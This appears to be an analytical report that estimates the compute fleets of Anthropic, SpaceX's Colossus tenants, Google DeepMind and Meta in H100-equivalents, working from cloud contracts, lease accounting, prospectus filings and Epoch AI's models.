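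The total rose slightly within a week, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, at least partly because one contract grew. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* compares the filings and finds that the Microsoft minimum rose from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion. The newer filing also disclosed that Lambda, whose $41.3 billion contract is among the larger ones in the total, had failed to secure a building in time. Either side can now cancel $34.9 billion of that contract. Neither has done so, and Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to.

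### What was running

The figure of 1.4 GW for the end of 2025 comes from OpenAI, which estimated the capacity of its rival Anthropic in a memo to its own investors. Epoch AI gives the figure a wide range, 1.0 to 1.9 GW, which also covers most of the uncertainty about whether OpenAI meant facility power rather than IT power.

Anthropic's fleet combines Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so Epoch AI cannot convert the power with Nvidia's sales mix as it does for OpenAI. It assumes that Trainium2 chips drew about 52% of the power and supplied 754 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia chips and TPUs turn out to be so close in efficiency that it treats them as one group, at 977 H100e per megawatt. With a median of 1,380 MW:

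1,380 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty in the power figure. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

The calculation above implies about 540,000 H100e of Trainium2, which is within the range of 500,000 to 700,000 that Epoch AI estimates from two Amazon sites. Amazon built the first, a campus in Indiana, for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. The second site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably also served Anthropic.

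Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with its capacity. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, yet it had about 75% as much power at the end of the year. Epoch AI lists several possible explanations: Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or deliver less computation per watt, or the two sets of figures may use different accounting methods.

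Anthropic's own accounts, published since, help to weigh these figures. They show $7.3 billion of compute spending in 2025, of which $2.33 billion fell in the first half. The second half therefore accounted for about 68% of the total, compared with 62% if spending had grown smoothly at the rate Epoch AI derives from the press figures. Tom's Hardware also reports that revenue per dollar of compute was $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which implies compute spending of about $5.6 billion in that quarter and $3.4 billion in the one before. At annual rates, spending was $9.9 billion in the second half of 2025 and $13.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A rate of about $12 billion at the turn of the year lies between those two rates.

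| Measure for 2025 | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Spending over the year, press figures | 42% |
| Spending over the year, with Anthropic's own $7.3 billion | 45% |
| Annual rate of spending at year-end | About 49% |
| H100e at year-end | 68% |
| Disclosed or estimated power at year-end | 74% |

Late growth closes only a small part of the gap, and OpenAI's spending may have been concentrated late in the year too. Lower efficiency per watt accounts for part of the difference between the last two rows. The remaining gap, between 49% and 68%, must come from price or error. At $12 billion a year, 1.19 million H100e cost about $1.15 per H100e-hour, whereas OpenAI's year-end spending rate and its 1.74 million H100e imply about $1.60. A 28% discount is believable for a fleet that relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google, since those companies don't pay Nvidia's margin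 on them.

The gap could also exist because OpenAI exaggerated Anthropic's capacity, but a company writing to its investors has more reason to understate a competitor's capacity than to exaggerate it. The low price and the high power figure can both be right.

Growth during 2025 is less certain than the year-end level. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with a range of 145,000 to 298,000, so the fleet appears to have grown 5.7-fold in a year. But Epoch AI calculated the 2024 figure from spending and an assumed price of about $1.95 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic was already getting a large discount in 2024, it had more chips than estimated that year and its fleet grew more slowly in 2025.

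Two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told The New York Times that the company expected to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. That 3.5 GW would be about 2.6 million H100e at the Trainium2 ratio and 4.2 million at the ratio for Nvidia's GB200. Nobody has published the mix of chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's running capacity was about a tenth of the 14.8 GW that The Information reported as contracted, and 3.5 GW would be about a quarter.

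### Contract terms that decide what counts

Anthropic's contracts with the three large cloud companies are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Reuters quotes the term for Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon agreement has similar terms, and Anthropic can leave either contract only if the supplier materially breaches it and fails to fix the breach. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the three minimums on 2 November and notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity.

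Take-or-pay therefore makes future payments more certain, but doesn't make the chips arrive sooner. Once they arrive, the developer pays the same whether or not it uses them, so it has good reason to give spare chips to its researchers.

A legal obligation also doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will be able to pay. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) compares the commitments with the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments that the company held at the end of September. The commitments are almost seven times as large. The listing raised about $81 billion more, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), and the company is counting on revenue growth for the rest.

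For a near-term count, a contract's start date matters more than its size. Google's minimum runs from April 2026, Amazon's from May and Microsoft's from November. Some of the Broadcom equipment came online in 2026, and more will follow from 2027, when AMD's first chips are also due. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, leaving about half for 2031 or later.

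Some contracts reserve capacity that the developer may never take. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026) describes the Amazon agreement as more than $100 billion of spending over ten years, with up to 5 GW of Trainium capacity. The dollar figure is a minimum and the gigawatt figure is a maximum, so they correspond to different amounts of compute. Based on the estimates above, Anthropic was paying roughly $8.6 billion a year for each gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that price, $11 billion a year would rent about 1.3 GW, around a quarter of the 5 GW. A headline total in gigawatts may therefore include a lot of capacity that nobody has yet promised to pay for.

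Other terms protect against suppliers that may not deliver. According to Radar Digital, $213.8 billion (24%) of the November total depends on conditions the parties have yet to meet or comes with termination rights they can exercise. The conditions include the supplier's ability to raise money, secure a site and obtain regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion (6%) of the $69.8 billion then due within twelve months was subject to such conditions or rights, so the forecast for the coming year is much firmer than the one for the 2030s. The largest deal with a cancellation right is with Musk's company (now part of SpaceX), and either side can leave it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

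Dependence on outside finance is a particular weakness of the newer suppliers, which borrow to buy chips before they receive rent for them. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), summarising a Fortune report, describes one such arrangement. A new company will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment with $63 billion from Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone, then lease the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom has promised to cover the difference, up to about $43 billion.

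Broadcom's guarantee makes the chips easier to fund and so more likely to be built. It protects the lenders but not Anthropic's access to the chips, because after a default the equipment would go to someone else. The $63 billion should not be added to Anthropic's commitments, since the lease payments that will repay it are presumably already in the Broadcom total.

Long-term contracts can also understate capacity, because they leave out compute bought under short-term commitments. When demand exceeded its contracted supply in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on such compute, which Rijo reports cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term supply. At an assumed $3 per H100e-hour, $5.0 billion would rent about 750,000 H100e for three months.

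### Leases and the control of an asset

American accounting rules divide Anthropic's contracts into leases and services, and the dividing line is close to the question of who controls a chip. Under Topic 842 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's code, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. The test has these parts:

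- The asset must be physically distinct, such as a particular building or set of racks. It doesn't count as identified if the supplier has the practical ability to substitute another throughout the period and would benefit from doing so.
- The customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset during the period.
- The customer must have the right to direct the asset's use, which normally means deciding how and for what purpose it runs.

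Suppose a developer rents 10,000 specific TPUs in racks set aside for it, and also buys the use of 10,000 TPUs from a cloud company that can supply them from any of its data centres and gains by moving the work around. The first contract is a lease, but the second is a service because it has no identified asset, even though the developer may run the same research under both. Counting only leases would leave out half of the developer's usable compute.

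The rule can also overstate a developer's compute. A developer that rents an entire empty data centre controls the use of an identified asset, but the building performs no calculations. For accounting purposes, a lease begins when the owner makes the asset available to the customer. For a building, that may be months before anyone has installed chips and connected them to power.

The right to direct how chips are used is nevertheless very close to operational control. Once a chip lease has begun and the chips are installed and powered, the lease is strong evidence that the developer has compute it can switch between serving customers and research. Cloud capacity needs a separate check of the contract, because its absence from the list of leases doesn't show whether the developer has that control.

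A lease normally goes on the developer's balance sheet once it begins. Until then, a signed lease appears only in a note to the accounts. The $321 billion at the end of June was for leases that had been signed but had not begun, so it represented contracted capacity at best, and part of it was for floor space.

Anthropic's contracts are becoming harder to interpret because it rents chips and buildings separately. IBTimes UK describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which the company leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities that others operate for it. A gigawatt of chips then appears in one contract and the gigawatt of building that houses it in another. Adding the payments in the two contracts gives the correct dollar total, but adding the gigawatts counts the same capacity twice. Cloud prices per H100e-hour cover both chips and building, so applying them to the chip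 lease alone also gives the wrong answer.

### From one commitment to H100e in 2028

The Nscale contract is a good one to convert because its size is published in both dollars and megawatts. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions* gives about $45 billion over six years for 460 MW of capacity with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at a planned West Virginia campus, expected online in late 2027. Tom's Hardware puts the maximum at $44.6 billion and reports that Nscale bills only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

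The calculation for 2028 needs several assumptions:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power under contract | 460 MW | Reported |
| Share that is IT power | 1 | Assumed, as the reports call it computing capacity |
| H100e per MW | 2,400 | Assumed, about twice the GB200's ratio |
| Full capacity | 1.10 million H100e | 460 × 2,400 |
| Delivery | Evenly from 1 January to 30 June 2028 | Assumed, slightly later than Nscale's target |
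| Average share in operation during 2028 | 0.75 | Half on average until June, all of it afterwards |
| Share allotted to Anthropic | 1 | Assumed sole tenant |
| Average for 2028 | 828,000 H100e | 1.10 million × 0.75 |

The same contract adds nothing to Anthropic's compute in 2026 or 2027. Its $44.6 billion over six years is $7.4 billion a year, or about $0.77 per H100e-hour at full capacity. This is well below 2025 prices, as expected if newer chips do more work per dollar, but it may also mean that the assumed 2,400 H100e per megawatt is too high.

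Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | End of 2028 (H100e) | Average for 2028 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 million | 828,000 |
| 460 MW is facility power, at a ratio of 1.3 to IT power | 849,000 | 637,000 |
| Vera Rubin is no better per watt than the GB200 | 557,000 | 417,000 |
| Delivery starts six months later | 1.10 million | 276,000 |
| Dollars converted at $1.34 per H100e-hour, ignoring the power figure | 633,000 | 475,000 |

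A six-month delay doesn't change the year-end count, but it removes two-thirds of the work the chips could do that year. For a forecast of training runs in 2028, the date Nscale finishes the building deserves more attention than the chip's specifications. The crudest mistake would be to divide the whole $44.6 billion by one year's rent at $1.34 an hour, which gives 3.8 million H100e.

There are not enough details to repeat this for every contract, but the near-term payments allow a rough check on the reported gigawatts. If Anthropic has 3.5 GW at the end of 2026 and doubles it smoothly during 2027, it will average about 4.2 GW over the twelve months from October 2026. The $70.7 billion due in that period comes to about $17 billion per gigawatt-year. That is close to the $16 billion in the Nscale contract but about twice what Anthropic seems to have been paying at the end of 2025. More expensive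 chips could explain the rise, as could rent on buildings that don't have their equipment yet. Capacity may also be higher than 3.5 GW, which the Times's sources gave as a lower bound.

### Serving customers and research

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This covers cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates from the prospectus how the money was divided:

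| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The figure for paying customers is Anthropic's whole cost of revenue, so it is an upper limit on the compute that went to them. The last row is broader than research in the ordinary sense because it includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude in their daily work. The split is also in dollars, so if Anthropic serves customers on chips that cost less per H100e than the ones it uses for training, customers take more than 27% of its H100e.

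Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available, so with more chips it might have devoted a larger share of its compute to customers. It runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and can move chips between uses, so the 27% spent on customers still counts as usable for research.

The split narrows Anthropic's gap with OpenAI in research compute. OpenAI's fleet was nearly 50% larger at the end of 2025, but OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research, which left about 870,000 H100e for research. If Anthropic had divided its fleet at that time in the same proportions as in the following six months, it would have had at least 790,000 H100e for research and internal work, about a tenth less than OpenAI.

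## Colossus: one cluster, several tenants

Colossus is a pair of data-centre campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to develop its Grok models. SpaceX merged with xAI in early 2026 and owns both campuses, and the lab is now called SpaceXAI. In May 2026 SpaceX began renting capacity to other AI developers, first to Anthropic and then to Google and the startup Reflection AI. SpaceX and its three tenants all build AI models, so an error in dividing the capacity among them makes the estimate for one competitor too high and the estimate for another too low.

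### The fleet before the first tenant

Epoch AI counts the chips in Colossus, relying largely on SpaceX's statements. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 GB200s, which added another 278,000 H100e. The total was 554,000 H100e, up from about 167,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI assumes that all of it served xAI.

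The lab also rented some chips itself. It trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s at Oracle in 2024 and may well have kept renting them. SpaceX's prospectus reports only how much a combined expense for infrastructure and cloud computing rose in 2025. The increase was about $1.8 billion, and much of it was probably depreciation on networking and buildings. Epoch AI infers cloud spending of $1 billion to $2 billion a year, enough to rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. Epoch's model uses a slightly wider range, with a median of 61,000 H100e.

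Epoch AI has published two medians for the lab's total at the end of 2025. The post that launched the explorer gives 615,000 H100e, and the methodology page gives 635,000. The lower figure equals 554,000 plus 61,000. The higher figure probably reflects the methodology page's model, which includes a one-in-three chance that some of the next 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 were already running on 31 December. The two figures seem to come from different versions of the model, because the launch post's 90% range starts at 551,000, below the 554,000 that the methodology page treats as certain. The 3% gap hardly matters, but a median is best quoted with the range from the same page.

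### Dividing the site

Rented compute should be counted for the tenant and not the owner. Epoch AI therefore excludes from a lab's total any compute that its parent company rents to others. Otherwise, the 280,000 H100e that Anthropic rented at Colossus 1 would be counted twice. Adding them to SpaceX's 1.4 million in mid-2026 would give 1.68 million for a site that held 1.4 million.

The transfer should take place when the tenant gets access to the chips, which may be months after the parties sign. The ledger below covers the two Colossus sites but not the chips that SpaceXAI rents elsewhere. All figures are in H100e.

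| Date | Colossus total | Anthropic | Google | Reflection AI | Left for SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 167,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 167,000 |
| End of 2025 | 554,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 554,000 |
| Mid-2026, subtracting Colossus 1 only | 1.4 million | 280,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 million |
| Mid-2026, subtracting part of Colossus 2 as well | 1.4 million | 516,000 | 0 | 0 | 880,000 |
| October 2026 | 1.76 million | 516,000–690,000 | 278,000 | 45,000 | 750,000–920,000 |

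The table has two rows for mid-2026 because Anthropic's share depends on how much of Colossus 2 it rented. When Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May, it mentioned only Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 MW, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. Epoch AI subtracts that site and estimates around 1.1 million H100e for SpaceXAI.

That remainder is probably too high. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic also planned to add GB200s at Colossus 2 throughout June. SpaceX's revised prospectus, as quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*, put the contracted capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across both sites. If 230,000 of these were at Colossus 1, the other 95,000 were at Colossus 2. If those 95,000 were GB200s, they would add about 240,000 H100e, bringing Anthropic's total to about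 516,000 H100e and leaving SpaceXAI with about 880,000.

The October row is less certain. SpaceX reportedly had 1.4 GW of computing capacity at the end of June (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and 1.7 GW at the end of September (Gulf News, *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*). If the extra 0.3 GW is IT power for GB200s at Colossus, it adds about 360,000 H100e.

Google was to rent 110,000 GPUs from October for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes they are Blackwells, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI pays $150 million a month through 2029. At that rate, the contract's total value of $6.3 billion covers 42 months, so payments should have begun in July 2026. The ledger's figure of 45,000 H100e for Reflection AI assumes it pays the same price per H100e as Google. Anthropic's range in that row comes from its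 payments, which the price check below converts to H100e.

By these estimates, the site grew by about a quarter between June and October, but the part left for SpaceX's own lab stayed roughly level or shrank. SpaceXAI's column may soon cover Cursor's team too. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes coding tools, in 2026, and Epoch AI expects to count the two teams' compute together.

Subtracting Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI's compute exaggerates what the lab gave up. Bloomberg found that SpaceX had trouble with latency and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity, and it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1 were therefore available to the lab but not fully useful to it, and Anthropic may get more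 work from the same chips.

If Google lets its cloud customers use the GPUs it rents from SpaceX, the rule applies again, and those GPUs count as the customers' compute. Each chip counts toward the total of the last company in the chain, the one that decides what the chip runs.

### Terms that changed within six months

SpaceX first published the terms of the Anthropic deal on 20 May 2026. Under the terms quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The headline figure in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the sum of those payments.

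A week later, Musk wrote that SpaceX had agreed to a much shorter term, a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* notes that the filing did not mention a six-month lease. The final prospectus in June came closer to his description. It ruled out notice during the first three months, which makes the minimum about 180 days once the 90 days' notice is added. But if the notice period starts only after a full 180-day lease, the minimum would be nine months.

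Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare the June terms with those that Anthropic filed in October, after the companies had amended the agreements:

| Filing | Payment at full capacity | Maximum total | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May | $1.25 billion a month | About $45 billion | 90 days after notice |
| SpaceX, June | $1.25 billion a month | $44–46 billion | Early November 2026 |
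| Anthropic, October | About $3.1 billion a month | $120.5 billion | April to June 2027, depending on the contract |

Anthropic expects to have all of the capacity by December 2026. Neither side can cancel one agreement until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. After that, either side can give notice, and the agreement ends 90 days later.

The maximum total is a poor measure of what Anthropic must pay. Even if both agreements lasted until the end of June 2027, the seven months from December would cost about $22 billion at $3.1 billion a month, less than a fifth of $120.5 billion. Payments before December add to this, but Anthropic has not published those fees.

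*SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Google's deal required SpaceX to deliver the 110,000 GPUs by 30 September, and that Google could withdraw or take fewer until then. Google cannot give notice until after 31 December 2026. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) lists Google among SpaceX's paying customers in October, which suggests that the deal went ahead, though possibly with fewer GPUs.

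Cape Fear Advisors calculate that at most about $9 billion of the $75 billion headline value of the Anthropic and Google deals was firm. That figure assumes Anthropic could give notice from the day it signed, as the May filing implied. The June terms, which rule out notice for the first three months, raise the maximum to about $13 billion. SpaceX's own accounts also suggest that most of the headline value was not firm. SiliconANGLE reports $14.1 billion of contracted sales from all the cloud agreements signed in the second quarter, which is about a sixth of their combined headline value, including $6.3 billion from Reflection AI.

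### What the rent implies about the number of chips

The Colossus contracts offer a rare chance to test the spending method because SpaceX published both the payment and the number of chips. Each price below is the monthly payment divided by the H100e rented and by 730, the hours in an average month.

| Contract | H100e | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it rented Colossus 1 only | 280,000 | $6.12 |
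| Anthropic, with 325,000 GPUs at both sites | 516,000 | $3.32 |
| Google, from October 2026 | 278,000 | $4.53 |
| Long contracts in 2025 | – | About $1.34 |

The figure of about $6 is an upper bound, because the $1.25 billion a month also paid for part of Colossus 2. The better estimate for Anthropic is about $3.30, still two and a half times the long-contract price. This estimate does not depend heavily on which GPUs Anthropic got at Colossus 2. It would rise to about $4.60 if all 95,000 were Hoppers, which is unlikely because Epoch AI describes the site as filled with Blackwells.

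If SpaceX had disclosed the payment but not the chips, $15 billion a year at $1.34 per H100e-hour would imply that Anthropic rented about 1.3 million H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025, and two and a half times what Anthropic seems to have rented. The estimate for SpaceXAI would then be too low, because subtracting 1.3 million from the site's 1.4 million would leave it with around 100,000 H100e, fewer than it had at the end of 2024, while it was training Grok 5.

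Rising market prices explain only a small part of the difference. The 30% increase that Epoch AI noted in May would raise $1.34 to about $1.74. Anthropic also needed chips that were already running, and it made only a short commitment, so SpaceX bore the risk of losing its tenant. The rent covered processors, storage and networking besides the GPUs, but most cloud contracts cover those too.

An estimate based on spending therefore needs a separate price for each kind of contract. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX received $5.03 billion, or 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue, from a customer it calls "Customer B". Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic, and the amount nearly equals the $5.0 billion that Anthropic says it spent that quarter on compute under short-term commitments. Most of that short-term compute was therefore probably at Colossus. The payment would cover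 an average of about 690,000 H100e over the quarter at $3.32 per H100e-hour, about 500,000 at Google's $4.53, or 1.7 million, nearly the whole site, at $1.34. The ledger uses 516,000 as its lower figure instead of 500,000 because 516,000 H100e were already under contract in June.

Averaging prices across a developer's bill works only while the mix of contracts is stable. Anthropic's short-term spending jumped in 2026, so a model calibrated on its 2025 bill would wrongly convert much of the increase into additional chips.

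### Capacity that a competitor can take back

Anthropic directs the work of the chips it rents, so they count toward its usable compute on any day the agreements are in effect, regardless of the 90-day clause. The clause matters for a forecast for late 2027, because both agreements could have ended by then.

How much capacity is at risk is also uncertain. For $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would have about 940,000 H100e at Google's price or about 1.3 million at the June price. How much this leaves for SpaceXAI depends on how fast the site grows. Epoch AI forecasts about 1.8 million H100e at Colossus 2 by early 2027, or roughly 2.1 million with Colossus 1, which would leave SpaceXAI with 0.5 to 0.8 million. SpaceX has a higher target of around 3 GW by the end of 2026, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. If the added power again supplied GB200s, that would be about 3.3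 million H100e, and SpaceXAI would keep 1.7 to 2.1 million.

One way to account for the exit right is to multiply the capacity by the probability that the agreements survive. If Anthropic has 1 million H100e at Colossus and a forecaster gives the agreements a 70% chance of lasting until the end of 2027, the expected amount is 700,000. But Anthropic will probably have either the full million or nothing, so a forecast of whether it can carry out a particular training run should treat these as separate scenarios.

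The forecast also has to account for where the chips go. If SpaceX took back 1 million H100e for its own lab, Anthropic would lose a million and SpaceXAI would gain a million, so the difference between them would change by 2 million. If SpaceX rented the chips to someone else, only Anthropic's total and the new tenant's would change. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could do either, and that the shortage of compute would make finding new customers easy.

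Both companies have reasons to leave. Anthropic seems to have paid about $1.15 per H100e-hour across its fleet at the end of 2025, so it could save money by giving up Colossus once its cheaper long-term capacity arrives, and its total compute need not fall. A withdrawal by SpaceX would hurt Anthropic more, and Musk has raised the possibility. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as promising a "reasonable off-ramp" but adding that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became "super tight". Anthropic would find the capacity hardest to replace under those conditions, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that it could rent the lost chips elsewhere at the usual price.

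For now, SpaceX has strong financial reasons to keep its tenant. Sriram reports that SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out capacity. Rental prices are still rising, so SpaceX may prefer to use its right to give notice as leverage for a higher price. The two companies have already expanded the deal and postponed the first possible exit, which suggests that the arrangement will continue.

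There is little evidence about 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts. According to the summary, which circulated on 11 November, the contract would end no later than mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. As of 17 November, there were no reports that either side had given notice.

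Ninety days would be enough for Anthropic to finish a short training run before it lost the chips, but it would still have to serve customers afterward. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic took the Colossus capacity mainly for inference. Anthropic moves chips freely between serving customers and research, so it could replace the lost inference capacity by taking chips from its researchers, even if no research had run in Memphis.

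## Google DeepMind and Meta: a lab's share of its parent's chips

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) get most of their compute from their parent companies, Google and Meta, which buy the chips and decide how many each lab may use. Neither lab pays rent that could be divided by a price to estimate its compute, and neither has disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI therefore starts with the parent's whole fleet, then estimates how much of it is running and how much of that the lab uses.

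### The parent's fleet

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, including 3.73 million from its own TPUs and 1.23 million from Nvidia chips. Meta owned about 2.31 million, including 1.84 million from Nvidia chips and 458,000 from AMD chips. Meta's total excludes the chips it designs itself, which were few in 2025.

The TPU count is based on the revenue of Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner. Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to each customer, but it has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024. Epoch AI raised that to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking share of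 Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was driving that spending up.

### Deployment lag

Many of these chips were not yet running, because of the deployment lag between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. Epoch AI assumes the same lag as in its OpenAI model, about one quarter with a range of half a quarter to two, and calculates:

operational share = fleet owned one lag earlier ÷ fleet owned now

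The result depends on growth as well as on the lag. Google's owned fleet grew about 3.7-fold during 2025 and Meta's about 2.8-fold. If both had grown at a constant rate, these shares would have been running at the end of the year:

| Lag | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 85% | 88% |
| One quarter | 72% | 77% |
| Two quarters | 52% | 60% |
| Epoch AI's median | 69% | 74% |

The same delay has a larger effect on Google because more of its chips were new. Epoch AI's medians are slightly below the figures in the one-quarter row, probably because both companies bought more heavily late in the year. The discount removes about 1.56 million H100e from Google's fleet and about 590,000 from Meta's. The amount removed from Google's fleet is almost as large as the final estimate for DeepMind.

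The evidence for the lag is thin and comes mainly from CoreWeave's installation times. CoreWeave may install chips faster or slower than Google does in its own buildings. Applying one lag to every chip also introduces an error. Epoch AI illustrates this with an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start at once. With Google's growth, about 2.6 million H100e would then be running. The average wait is eight months, but applying eight months to every chip would give only 2.1 million, because the chips that start at once come disproportionately from the latest and largest purchases.

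Customers eventually stop buying chips they can't install, so Epoch AI treats continued strong sales as a sign that no severe bottleneck delayed installation in the recent past.

### DeepMind's share of Google

Google Cloud sells compute and AI services to outside customers, and DeepMind's models run both there and in Google's own products. The calculation treats the two halves separately:

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

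| Step | Median | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25 to 5.85 million | Chip makers' revenue and analysts' estimates |
| Share in operation | 69% | 55 to 88% | Assumed lag and estimated growth |
| Share serving Google Cloud | 50% | 45 to 55% | Statement by the finance chief |
| DeepMind's part of the Cloud half | 35% | 20 to 61% | Guess, with a rough upper limit |
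| DeepMind's part of the internal half | 57% | 40 to 81% | Guess, informed by research spending |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Result |

The even split between Cloud and internal use has the best support. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, has said that Google expected about half of its computing capacity to go to Cloud in 2025, and just over half in 2026. Epoch AI notes that she may have been measuring power, dollars or computing speed, but the choice makes little difference. If she meant dollars, Cloud has all of Google's Nvidia chips, and TPUs cost 44% less per H100e (a discount based on a SemiAnalysis comparison of recent chips), then Cloud would have about 40% of the H100e, and DeepMind's total would rise only to about 1.65 million.

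DeepMind gets part of the Cloud half because Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's family of models. The rest goes to running other developers' models and to customers who rent chips, including Anthropic. No one has published the proportions, so Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's part by comparing Google with its competitors. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, ranks Google third in AI for businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference, so Gemini's business customers should have needed less than that too. At 35% of the Cloud half, they would have used about 600,000 H100e.

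Anthropic's accounts, published after Epoch AI made this estimate, suggest a tighter limit. Serving paying and free users took at most 49% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 34% a year later. Anthropic has a fleet of 1.19 million H100e, so those shares imply at most 400,000 to 580,000 for all its inference. The 600,000 figure for Google's third-placed business therefore looks high, unless Google uses more compute per dollar of sales. Lowering DeepMind's share of the Cloud half to 25% would reduce DeepMind's total to about 1.4 million.

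The internal half covers DeepMind's research, the Gemini app, the AI-written answers in Google Search, and everything else Google does with AI. Alphabet reports some of this spending under "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and consists mostly of AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute. If Alphabet spent the same proportion of its line on compute, at $1 per H100e-hour, that would have paid for about 800,000 H100e running all year. The estimate would be higher if the hourly price were lower, and lower if it excluded the legal and philanthropic costs in the same line.

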